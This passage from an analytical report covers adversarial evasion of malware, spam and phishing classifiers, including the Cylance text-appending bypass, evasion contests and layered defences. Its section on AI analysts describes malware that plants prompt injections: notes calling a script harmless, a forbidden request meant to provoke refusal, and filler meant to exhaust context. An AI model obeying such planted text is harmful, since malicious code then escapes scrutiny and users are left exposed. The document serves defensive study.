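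These guarantees are exact, because the program can classify every chunk. But they apply only to malware that the vote flags by a clear margin. If an attacker hides a small malicious part in a large harmless program, most chunks may be harmless, and the detector will then miss the file even without a further attack. Not every detector that votes has a guarantee. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) lists a chunk-based one from 2024 whose designers tested its resistance to attacks but gave no certificate.

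Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, delete bytes at random instead. Suppose the program deletes each byte with probability $p$, and a share $\mu$ of the reduced copies look malicious. An attacker then replaces $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, the program deletes all of the replaced bytes, leaving exactly what it would have left of the original file. Only the remaining share of copies, $1-p^r$, can get a different verdict, so the new share of malicious votes is at least

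$$\mu - (1 - p^r).$$

This stays at or above one half as long as

$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \mu)}{\log p}.$$

A longer proof gives the same limit for bytes that the attacker adds or removes. If the program deletes 99.5% of the bytes and 95% of the copies look malicious, no change of up to 119 bytes can alter the verdict. The guarantee extends to only 138 bytes even if all the copies look malicious.

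On one collection of Windows files, the median guarantee at this setting was 137 bytes, about as high as the formula allows. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. For 91% of the files, the detector's answer was correct and guaranteed to stay correct after any change of up to 128 bytes. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median guarantee to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7%. On a second collection, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points for a median guarantee of only 68 bytes. The guarantees hold with high probability, not certainty, because the program can classify only a sample of the possible copies.

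Huang and colleagues also lowered the share of malicious votes needed to flag a file, which raised the median for malware to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. But Gibert and colleagues object that strong attacks usually change thousands of bytes. In tests with no limit on the number of changes, Huang and colleagues' method made four of six published attacks less successful than they were against an undefended MalConv, although most of those attacks went far beyond its guarantee.

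### Thirty detectors on the same files

Papers on defences use different files and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 static detectors on the same set of roughly 600,000 Windows programs from 2017 or earlier, then tested them on similar files, on files from 2019 to 2022, and on disguised malware. Twenty-four of the detectors used some form of smoothing and had to rely on a plain majority vote. The other six used a threshold that gave 1% false alarms.

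The table shows some of the results. The accuracy and attack scores both run from 0 to 1. The accuracy score accounts for both missed malware and false alarms. The attack score averages how much disguised malware a detector still catches as the changes grow from a few bytes to several megabytes. The times are calculated from the benchmark's speed scores, which were measured on an ordinary processor.

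| Detector | Similar files | Later files | Under attack | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees using the EMBER property list | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| BBDnn, a network that reads the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| BBDnn with fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| BBDnn with random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
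| MalConv with fixed-size chunks | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| MalConv with random deletion | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 1.7 |

The best detector, a design from 2018, was a set of decision trees that used properties chosen by experts. It led in every test except speed and was almost perfect on similar files, even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

Smoothing made both networks in the table easier to fool, probably because the strongest attacks copied large amounts of material from harmless programs into the malware, and the chunks or reduced copies containing this material were counted as votes for "harmless". This doesn't contradict the certificates, which apply only to changes within their limits. The smoothed detectors did worse even though the test favoured them. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers used disguises made for other detectors. Several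 of the researchers had also helped to develop the chunk method, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

BBDnn's high score under attack calls for some caution because the detector reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, and much of the added content fell beyond that point. An attacker who knew this could instead try to move the malicious part past the first 100 kilobytes.

Random deletion was also slow, even though the benchmark used only 100 copies of each file. A certificate would have needed about 4,000 copies, so Ponte, Gibert and colleagues left certified accuracy out of their comparison. They also left out adversarial training, because the fastest published method had needed 5.7 days for three passes through fewer than 300,000 files. It is therefore unknown how a detector like GreedyBlock's would compare with the decision trees.

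### Combining several kinds of detector

Antivirus companies usually combine several methods, so a disguise that fools one classifier may still fail. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a system of this kind, based on what companies have disclosed about their products. It examines each file in up to three stages:

1. **Signatures.** The system looks for 236 byte patterns known from malware. The researchers had discarded every pattern that matched a harmless training file. An allowlist clears known Windows files.
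2. **Static analysis.** Decision trees using the EMBER properties estimate the probability that the file is malicious. Extracting the properties takes about 0.26 seconds.
3. **Dynamic analysis.** An emulator, which imitates a Windows computer, runs the program, and a neural network classifies the record of what it did. Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds.

In the standard version, the emulator runs every file that the earlier stages have neither flagged nor found on the allowlist. This includes most harmless files, and emulating a million of them one after another would take about 94 days. Faster versions skip the emulator when static analysis gives a high-confidence result either way. The version that is fastest to train immediately clears any file that looks less than 3.7% likely to be malicious. It still caught about 96% of malware and took roughly a tenth of the standard version's time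 per file, but its false-alarm rate of about 1% would mean about 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless files.

The researchers then disguised 700 malicious programs by adding content to them. The standard version was the most robust in almost all the tests. Its signatures alone stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker knew them and could avoid adding content that matched.

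The fastest version to train was much easier to evade, because programs that the decision trees rated harmless enough were never emulated. Dynamic analysis stopped almost none of the programs that did reach the emulator. Its network was trained on only 3,373 records, compared with 67,611 in the standard version. A less extreme setting kept robustness within about 10 percentage points of the standard version on average. Disguised programs also slowed the system, because those that got past the first two stages had to go through the emulator.

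Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues expect their figures to overstate robustness, because their attacks targeted only the signatures and the static analysis. They found no stable public tools for disguising a program's behaviour, and attacking the whole system by trial and error would have meant waiting for the emulator after every attempt. But their assumption that an attacker might know the signatures is realistic, because antivirus products often store them on the customer's computer.

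## Attacks on commercial antivirus products

Anyone who buys an antivirus product may also get a copy of its classifier. In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, used such a copy to make almost any malicious program look harmless to CylancePROTECT. This product relied on machine learning more than most of its competitors did. BlackBerry had just bought its maker, Cylance, for $1.4 billion. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance said its software could detect malicious files two years before anyone had created them.

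### What Skylight Cyber found

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the product judged a Windows program. It examined the file's contents and turned the results into a list of 7,000 numbers. A neural network reduced these to 256 numbers, then to another 256, and finally to a single score:

$$s = \phi\big(C\,\phi(B\,\phi(Ax))\big).$$

Here $x$ is the list of 7,000 numbers, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are tables of weights, and $\phi$ is a function that keeps each result within a fixed range. The product logged the score on a scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless.

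A second mechanism could overrule this score. It contained descriptions of a few dozen groups of programs, and any file that closely resembled one of them counted as safe or malicious. The researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, suspected that Cylance had added these exceptions to correct the network's mistakes. One entry had the name of a popular online game.

To benefit from that exception, a malicious program would have had to match the game in thousands of properties, some very hard to change, so Ashkenazy and Zini looked for an easier way. They guessed that Cylance had also retrained the network to accept the game, and that this had biased it towards any file containing the same text. Many of the 7,000 numbers depended on the text in a file, and text is easy to add. They copied text from the game to the end of a malicious program, where it would not affect what the program did. The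 score of one version of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, rose from −852 to 999.

The method was much like one spammers had used for at least 15 years, adding good words to their messages. It was also easy to repeat, because the same text worked on most files. It got all ten programs on a May 2019 list of leading malware past the classifier. In a first test on 384 other malicious files, about 84% got through, according to Vice, and the average score rose from −920 to 630. Adding more of the text raised the average to 750 and the success rate to 88.54%, or 340 files. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the project took about a week, including the write-up (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

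### The fix and the dispute

Skylight published its results on 18 July without warning Cylance, but kept the name of the game secret until September. Ashkenazy said Skylight had not considered the problem a software vulnerability. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called publishing without warning irresponsible and said it had damaged Skylight's credibility.

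Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that the bypass was universal. The company said that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". It announced that the software that measures files would look for signs of tampering, that the model would detect when a few properties had too much influence on the score, and that the properties easiest to manipulate would no longer count. The company had already updated the scoring on its own servers, and customers' computers were to receive the fix within days.

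On 1 August 2019, the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, issued *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*. The notice gives Skylight's success rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's internal tests as 50%. The Center thought the difference hardly mattered, since an attacker would need little effort or skill at either rate. It expected the fix to stop the particular text Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder to find. But it did "not expect an easy solution", because the remaining properties would almost certainly still give an attacker enough room.

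They based this prediction mainly on attacks against image classifiers, and said they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made such attacks harder. However, the 2018 attacks on MalConv and other research detectors, described earlier, had already provided some evidence by fooling classifiers with altered versions of real Windows files.

Ashkenazy also doubted that a quick fix could last. He told Vice that the bias towards games was there to prevent false alarms, so removing it without bringing the false alarms back would be difficult. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, expected retraining to be quick. He conceded that the model might have given too much weight to certain properties as signs that a file was harmless.

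The evidence on the fix is mixed. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (6 September 2019) reports a test that the company requested from SE Labs, which evaluates security products. SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's technique and several others, and the updated product caught every version. The announcement does not give the number of files tested. A day later, Skylight reported that the attack still worked on Cylance's home edition. SE Labs had tested the business edition, which Skylight could not check, so both reports may be right.

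### One classifier and a whole computer

The Cylance case is strong evidence for the first three premises. The attackers fooled a commercial classifier, changed real files rather than just lists of their properties, and needed no access beyond a copy of the product. The attack was white-box in practice, even though Cylance had not published its model.

The fourth premise, that the error survives the rest of the process, has partial support. Skylight ran modified malware on virtual machines (simulated computers) protected by the Cylance product, and nothing blocked it. This weakens Cylance's argument that only one component had failed, because the other components could also have blocked the malware. Permeh said the product included signatures and fixed rules, but the machine-learning verdict took precedence over them.

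Skylight did not report what the malware went on to do, or which optional protections were switched on. BlackBerry Cylance pointed out that the product could also protect memory, control scripts and restrict attached devices. Of these, only memory protection seems likely to have helped much against an ordinary disguised program. BlackBerry Cylance separately sold detailed monitoring of customers' computers and a service in which its staff responded to attacks, and Skylight does not mention testing either. A company's mail server or web filter might also have stopped the file before it arrived.

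The case also does not show that other antivirus products had the same weakness. Ashkenazy thought that Symantec and Trend Micro relied too little on machine learning to be at risk. He suspected that a similar, though probably not identical, attack might work on two other companies' products, but he had not tested them.

### Contests in fooling detectors

In August 2019, the security companies Endgame, MRG Effitas and VMRay opened a public contest. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants had to alter 50 malicious Windows programs so that three detectors would not flag them, and the programs still had to work as before. Contestants had the code and weights of all three models. Getting every program past every detector earned the maximum of 150 points.

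The contest ran again in 2020 and 2021, with CUJO AI and Microsoft among its backers, and contestants could now enter their own detectors.

| Year | Detectors | People registered | Fooled at least one detector | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3, all public | about 70 | 11 | Maximum score |
| 2020 | 3, one of them public | about 60 | 5 | Maximum score |
| 2021 | 6, all from contestants | more than 120 | not reported | Between 25 and 32 programs past all six |

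The 2019 contestants knew the models' weights, so they could have used gradients to calculate their changes. The winner, William Fleshman, instead got all 50 programs past all three detectors by adding plain text, according to the security company CrowdStrike. Other contestants added parts of harmless programs or used packers, which compress or encrypt a program and unpack it when it runs. Jakub Debski of the antivirus company ESET scored a provisional 133 points, according to its *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world*. In a later talk, Hacktivity's *Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2020), the organisers concluded that finding one general method to fool all three detectors was "not that hard".

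Keeping the malware working was often harder than evading detection. MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, an organiser's account, mentions that adding new sections broke some of the programs. During the last five days of the 2020 contest, a software error led the system to accept programs that crashed. The organisers found the error after choosing Ryan Reeves as the winner, and Reeves lost first place when they corrected the results.

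The 2020 contest was closer to a real attack because contestants received only a verdict from each detector, and the number of queries decided ties. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil won. They stored the malicious program in encoded form inside another program and added unused imports. One of the three detectors was their own, which gave them an advantage.

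CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports a test in which an organiser submitted ten of the original programs and altered versions of them to VirusTotal. On average, 79% of the engines flagged the originals, 65% flagged versions with meaningless data added, 62% flagged the winners' versions, and 53% flagged versions repackaged with a common compression tool. The compression tool therefore worked better against these engines than the winning entry, although the winners had designed their entry for the contest's three detectors. Some engines flagged an altered program but not the original.

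The best defence in 2020 came from a team at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes their system, which combined several kinds of classifier with a defence that took earlier submissions into account. Such a defence can check for the pattern left by an attacker who submits a series of slightly changed versions, even if each version seems harmless.

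In 2021, nobody achieved the maximum malware score. All six detectors had false-alarm rates below 1%, and the best missed less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions designed to fool them, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021). The second figure makes the detectors look much safer than they were, because it includes every failed attempt, and an attacker needs only one working version of each program. Ceschin and Botacin won again, with 196 successes from 600 queries. A new phishing contest was easier. Four contestants got perfect scores against its detectors, and most contestants needed only five to eight queries per success.

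Simple methods won in every year for which the organisers describe the winning malware entries. An attacker who knows how programs work can often guess what a classifier will overlook. Mathematical attacks can still be useful, and contestants who queried the detectors were still carrying out a search.

David Elkind, a data scientist at CrowdStrike, proposed a way to make added text less effective. His method makes a "twin" of each training file by adding random text to the end, then trains a neural network to treat both files alike. It does this by minimising

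$$L + \lambda\,\|h(x)-h(x')\|,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ are the lists of numbers that the network computes internally for the original and its twin, and $\lambda$ sets how much their difference matters. With $\lambda$ at about 0.01 or 0.001, the network was harder to fool and also more accurate on some measures. Larger values made it less accurate. Elkind tested it with random text, though, while Skylight had chosen text that its target associated with harmless files. Resistance to the first is weak evidence of resistance to the second.

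### The other layers of an antivirus product

Modern antivirus products also use signatures of known malware, and adding text to a file does not change the code that those signatures match. MRG Effitas found that ordinary signature scanning still caught most of the contest files disguised this way.

Packers have almost the opposite effect. They hide the code that a signature would match, and although most antivirus engines can unpack common formats, a slight change to the packer can prevent this. Classifiers usually don't unpack files, and many count packing as a sign of malware. At least one machine-learning engine flagged the Windows calculator after the organiser packed it. A product that uses both signatures and a classifier is therefore harder to evade than one that uses either alone, but it will probably raise more false alarms.

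Both methods are static, meaning that they examine a file without running it. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that static detections by 11 commercial products mostly depend on a few small regions of a file.

Cloud reputation adds information from outside the file. The product sends the file's digital fingerprint to the maker's servers, which may have records of how long the file has existed, how many customers have it and whether a trusted company signed it. Disguising a file can do little to improve this record, because each altered version is a new file that nobody else has. The product can block an unfamiliar file, delay it or examine it more closely. However, a small company's new program is just as unfamiliar and may be treated the same way. Reputation is also less useful without an internet connection.

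Behaviour monitoring tracks what a program does after it starts. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, has to open and overwrite many files, and adding text to the program doesn't change that. The product can stop the ransomware once the pattern is clear, but it may already have encrypted some files. Malware that steals a password and sends it away gives the product less time. Some harmless programs also behave suspiciously. Backup software, for example, reads many files and may encrypt copies of them.

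Larger organisations often add endpoint detection and response, which records activity on each computer so that analysts can reconstruct an attack. If a disguised program connects to an unfamiliar server and then tries to log in to other machines, an analyst can disconnect the computer even though the classifier labelled the file as safe. Some organisations pay an outside company to provide this monitoring and response around the clock. This defence works only if someone notices the right alert in time, and too many false alarms make that less likely.

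Attackers can try to get past these layers too, and some use tools that disable the security software. But an attacker whose disguise fools only the static classifier must still get past the other layers. Attackers also can't fully test an attack in private when its success depends on the maker's servers or a human analyst.

### Text aimed at AI analysts

Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files. Typically, software extracts text from the file and gives it to a model, which produces a verdict or answers an analyst's questions. Malware authors have responded with prompt injection, adding text to the file that has no effect when the program runs but is meant to manipulate the model. Senders of phishing emails can use the same technique against email filters.

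In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described an early example, a malware prototype containing an instruction for AI models. The prototype looked like an experiment or a single component of something larger, and the instruction failed against the models that Check Point tried.

More recent cases come from real attacks. In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described a script that UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install another malicious program, but it also contained a comment, which the computer would ignore, asking for help building a nuclear weapon. A language model examining the script might refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. The group usually targets transport and energy organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers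 plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*.

ESET also describes similar tricks in software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public collections. Some contained false instructions to report the package as clean. Another repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would reach its text limit before it got to the malicious part.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, traces the practice through 84 malicious files from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family was a simple script that gave an attacker remote control of a computer. A note at the top told AI models that the script was harmless and did not need analysis. Over the next 15 months, the same note turned up word for word in nine other scripts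 from at least four sources. People evidently copied it because doing so took no effort, whether or not they knew that it worked.

The best techniques in Fetterman's study steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, so such text can sometimes influence a model, but a malware author could not rely on it. Neither ESET nor Talos identifies a commercial product that the text deceived during a real attack. ESET's evidence shows what UAC-0099 was trying to do and suggests that the group expected its target to use AI, but it does not show that the text stopped any scanner.

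A language model can help a criminal write malware faster without making it harder to detect. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found seven versions of one program built within six days, a pace that suggested help from AI. The company's file-analysis service classified all seven as malware.

Fetterman recommends keeping language models in the analysis but designing the system to treat text inside a file only as evidence, never as an instruction. The attacker's text must be readable to influence a model, so ordinary software can search for it too. Few legitimate programs contain instructions for an AI not to examine them, and Talos uses such instructions to find new malware.

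Language models can't reliably separate evidence from instructions, so other checks still matter. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) discusses spyware that uses a similar trick and notes that signature and behaviour rules still work against it. The systems most at risk give the beginning of a file to a language model first, without marking it as untrusted. If the model refuses to answer, the rest of the file remains unchecked, so the system should send the file to another detector or a human analyst instead of letting it through.

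## Whether criminals use such attacks, and what they would gain

In most experiments on digit classifiers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it only slightly, and wins if the network misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues call these the standard rules and argue that hardly any criminal has to follow them. A criminal can usually choose the starting point, make a change that anyone would notice, or reach the goal without making the classifier mislabel anything. In one of their examples, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match crops the picture or films a television screen so that copyright software doesn't recognise the match, and viewers accept the changes because they are watching for free.

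### Who would notice the change

The argument fits spam and malware well, because spammers and malware writers create their own material, which doesn't have to resemble an original. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that a malware writer would limit how many of the detector's measurements change. Advanced malware already encrypts its harmful part and varies the decryption code from copy to copy.

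The cheque comes closest to the standard rules, because the payee starts with paper that somebody else has written on. Even here, the change doesn't have to be invisible. Nobody else handles the paper in a phone deposit, and a visible blot harms the thief little more than an invisible change would, because the account holder can dispute the payment either way if the image still shows \$401. Gilmer and colleagues add that a mismatch between the image and the sum paid only helps the bank reverse the transaction sooner, so ordinary forgery may suit a thief better.

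A network trained to resist small changes can still fail on crude ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues by drawing a line across each digit at a random angle. They needed a median of six queries to find a line that caused an error. A payee could draw such a line with a ruler, but could not choose which wrong digit would result, and a cheque reader might reject the character.

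The simplest attack of all is to change nothing and hope for an ordinary error. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs makes this more likely to work. Suppose that a share $q$ of inputs are attacks, and that a defence adds $a$ to the error rate on ordinary inputs and takes $b$ off the error rate on attacked ones. If all errors cost the same, the defence is worthwhile when

$$q\,b > (1-q)\,a.$$

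For the MNIST networks described earlier, $a$ is 0.4 percentage points and $b$ is about 83, so attacks would have to make up about one input in 200. If a successful attack cost a bank ten times as much as an ordinary misreading, the threshold would be about one in 2,000. FinCEN's reports of fraud with stolen cheques amount to roughly one for every 300,000 cheques, although a report can cover several cheques and much fraud goes unreported.

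Ian Goodfellow disagrees with the paper's other authors about how to count errors. He argues that it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it, and use it against many models. The text that hid malware from Cylance's product met the first two conditions, since the same text worked on most files. An average error rate would not reveal such a weakness.

Gilmer and colleagues treat spam and malware as real contests between attackers and defenders, but complain that research on small changes seldom helps the defenders. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt and Ahmed of IBM make a related complaint that researchers often assume an attacker can bypass every defence outside the model, so the model alone must provide almost perfect protection.

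### What phishers do to a detector

The best field evidence comes from phishing websites, which many phishing messages link to. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined the records of a security company's commercial detector, which used several image classifiers, for instance to recognise logos and login forms. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages related to the 40 most commonly imitated domains. It could not classify 9,174 of them confidently and sent these to human analysts.

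Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these uncertain pages, stopping when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. Most of the rest had confused the detector for innocent reasons, such as a new logo. The 100 evasive pages used simple tricks, often more than one at a time. On 25 pages, the phisher had changed the style of the company's name, on 23 the logo was blurry, and on 20 it was cropped. Sixteen pages left out the company's name. Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text in a picture, as image spam did in 2006.

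The pages showed no sign that anyone had used gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove nobody did, because a blurred logo looks the same whether someone arrived at it by guesswork or by calculation. Still, a phisher who can succeed by simply blurring a logo has little reason to use gradients. One of the authors worked for Robust Intelligence, the company behind the attack on cheque software, so the finding goes against at least one commercial interest.

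A phishing page that gets past the detector must still fool a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed screenshots of real and fake pages to 470 people in the United States. Participants recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 63% of evasive ones drawn from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had found. The tricks that confused the software had apparently made people more suspicious.

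An ordinary phishing page fools 49% of viewers and an evasive one 37%. If the evasive page always gets past the detector, the phisher gains from using it once the detector blocks more than roughly 24% of ordinary pages. Any useful detector blocks far more than that, so the evasive page would fool more people overall. But the evasive pages in the study had not always got past the detector. Yuan and colleagues describe them as having bypassed it, whereas the original study reports only that the detector gave uncertain results and passed them to analysts.

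Attackers can also avoid this loss by choosing changes that don't make a page easier to recognise as phishing. Yuan and colleagues made their own evasive pages and tested them against a detector they had trained. People recognised 85% of the pages with added typing errors, but only 50% to 56% of those with a row of images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background, about the same as for ordinary phishing. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people who are not on their guard would probably do worse.

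### What companies and incident records report

Practitioners have mostly ranked adversarial examples well below other threats. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Asked which attack on machine learning would harm them most, ten organisations named poisoning, two named adversarial examples, and none named adversarial examples in the physical world. One security analyst said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and ordinary malware.

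That ranking is weak evidence about what attackers do, because only five of the 28 organisations interviewed had a working knowledge of the subject. Of the 25 that answered the question, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five of them described attacks on machine learning itself. The others reported data breaches, stolen computing power and similar problems, or gave too little detail to classify. Of the five cases, two concerned poisoning and three evasion. Two of the evasion cases involved image errors by self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. The third involved people who sent spam to improve their chances in a job search.

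A more relevant reply in the same survey came from a participant who had seen users submit different comments to find out what would trigger a company's abuse and spam filters, then share the results to help others get past them. This is a black-box evasion attack by ordinary people, without any mathematics. The participant mentioned it in answer to a question about a different kind of attack, so the count of three evasion cases excludes it. Practitioners at security companies considered evasion significantly more relevant than other participants did, though only 15 participants worked at such companies.

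Public records contain few clear cases of criminals using these attacks. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides on the study, Apruzzese says that none provided evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. The database also includes reports of researchers' demonstrations, such as Vice's article about Cylance, so the number of results is not a count of crimes.

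The same problem affects MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the US non-profit MITRE. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from this catalogue. It counts a case as real only if it happened outside academia, against the wishes of the organisation concerned, and with malicious intent. Many cases fail this test because researchers carried out the attack without meaning harm, sometimes on a working product. The attacks on Cylance's antivirus product and Proofpoint's mail filter are both in this group, so they prove that the products had weaknesses but not that criminals exploited them.

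*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade software that detects intruders on a network. Its authors have some interest in this conclusion, since they propose doing without expensive defences against those attacks.

### Malware made with AI

Many recent warnings about AI and malware concern criminals who use AI to write or run malware, which may or may not be built to fool a classifier. This use of AI is relevant here mainly because it could make malware easier to disguise.

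Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examines 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Some contained code written by a language model, some called a model while running, and some only had "ChatGPT" in their names. Only 12 of the samples turned up on customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies used to test their defences, or ordinary malware disguised as an AI product. Unit 42 says its company's products blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer, using the same methods that stop conventional malware.

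The figure of 12 probably understates criminals' use of such malware. Unit 42 searched for exact digital fingerprints, so it would miss malware that changes with every copy. The records also cover only one company's customers and end in June 2025, 14 months before the report came out, so they provide little information about attackers who use the AI systems of late 2026. But Unit 42 says in a separate publication that AI-related incidents are still a very small share of the activity it tracks.

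Another security company, Arctic Wolf, found that signature-based antivirus software detected no malicious code in 39% of its AI-assisted malware samples at the time it collected them. This is a serious problem for signature-based detection, but it doesn't show that the samples would also get past a classifier or behaviour monitoring. Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the samples to known attackers or targeted attacks.

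Some malware uses AI to avoid detection. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google discovered PROMPTFLUX, a program that prompts the Gemini language model every hour to rewrite its code. Frequent rewriting can defeat signature-based detection, but the program would be searching for a classifier's weak points only if it also learned which versions the classifier lets through.

### Could successful attacks be going unnoticed?

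The sceptics rely heavily on the absence of recorded attacks, but a successful evasion may leave no record. Apruzzese and colleagues could examine only pages that had made the detector uncertain. A phishing page that the detector confidently classified as safe would not have been among the 9,174. They may therefore have found only the tricks that partly worked and missed the most effective ones.

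How long an attack can stay hidden depends on the crime. Malware that copies files might go unnoticed for years. A phishing victim may report a stolen password, but investigators may not find out why the mail filter missed the message. A misread cheque is much harder to hide, because the account holder's statement shows the wrong sum next to an image of the cheque with the right one. If criminals were causing large numbers of cheques to be misread, customers' complaints should have exposed it, even if the banks didn't understand the cause.

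Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about attacks. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues found few reports of AI security incidents, and those they found left out important facts about the company and its system. This makes it hard to work out what the attackers wanted. The company that gave Apruzzese and colleagues its phishing data remained anonymous. Secrecy explains why few cases are public, but it is no reason to suppose that the hidden cases are more sophisticated than the known ones.

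Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, said in a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that he saw little reason to prioritise adversarial examples, because many more common attacks already got past detection. He added that the mathematical search would cost a criminal less than building a tool that could produce many varied attacks with no obvious common feature for defenders to recognise.

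### Cheaper trial and error

Berlin's point about expense now supports the opposite view, because if the main obstacle is the work of building and testing such a tool, an AI agent that can write and test software removes much of it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* also points out that an attacker without gradients could still make random changes, keep whichever worked best, and repeat.

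Contestants in the 2021 phishing contest had to get ten web pages past seven detectors. The contest shows how labour and queries can replace each other. The table compares the four teams with perfect scores.

| Final place | Queries | Time and work |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two people, last submission on day 42 |
| Second | 343 | not reported |
| Third | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
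| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winners saved queries by thinking carefully about how web pages work, partly because the rules rewarded using fewer queries. A criminal who can query a detector freely would be better off copying the fourth team. The times are only a rough guide to effort, since nobody worked continuously and the winners waited to see how others did.

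The seven versions of one ransomware program mentioned earlier, all built within six days, are some evidence that AI has begun to speed up this kind of work. Unit 42's products recognised all seven, but that is weak evidence of how detectors would fare against an agent with thousands of attempts and a private copy of the detector. None of the field studies has measured that.

AI agents help much less when the target limits attempts. An agent can scan a file with an antivirus product repeatedly, but it can't pay 10,000 versions of a cheque into a bank. Large online services also restrict testing. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, drawing on one co-author's experience of working there. Before any classifier examines a post's content, other layers check whether a program is controlling the account, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a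 normal user's. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

### The five premises for each system

The argument that adversarial examples threaten a system depends on all five premises introduced at the beginning. The table gives a judgement of each one, based on attacks that people have carried out or tested.

| Premise | Cheque reader | Mail filter | Malware detector |
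|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker can fool the model | Yes, on some cheques | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The change works on the real object | Untested in a real deposit | Yes | Often |
| 3. The attacker has enough access | Rarely | Usually | Usually |
| 4. The error survives other checks | Rarely | Often | Sometimes |
| 5. It beats simpler crime | Very unlikely | Yes, with simple methods | Sometimes, with simple methods |

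The case that criminals would gain from such attacks is weakest for cheques. The attack on licensed cheque software worked on 17% of cheques, including some that were misread as smaller amounts. A spammer or malware author has more freedom, because they can use any version that gets past the filter or detector.

A spammer only has to keep the altered message readable. Malware writers can add text to the end of a file with little risk of breaking the program, but more elaborate changes have broken many programs in tests. Nobody has shown that altered pixels in a cheque image still fool the cheque reader after the banking app compresses the image and the bank processes it.

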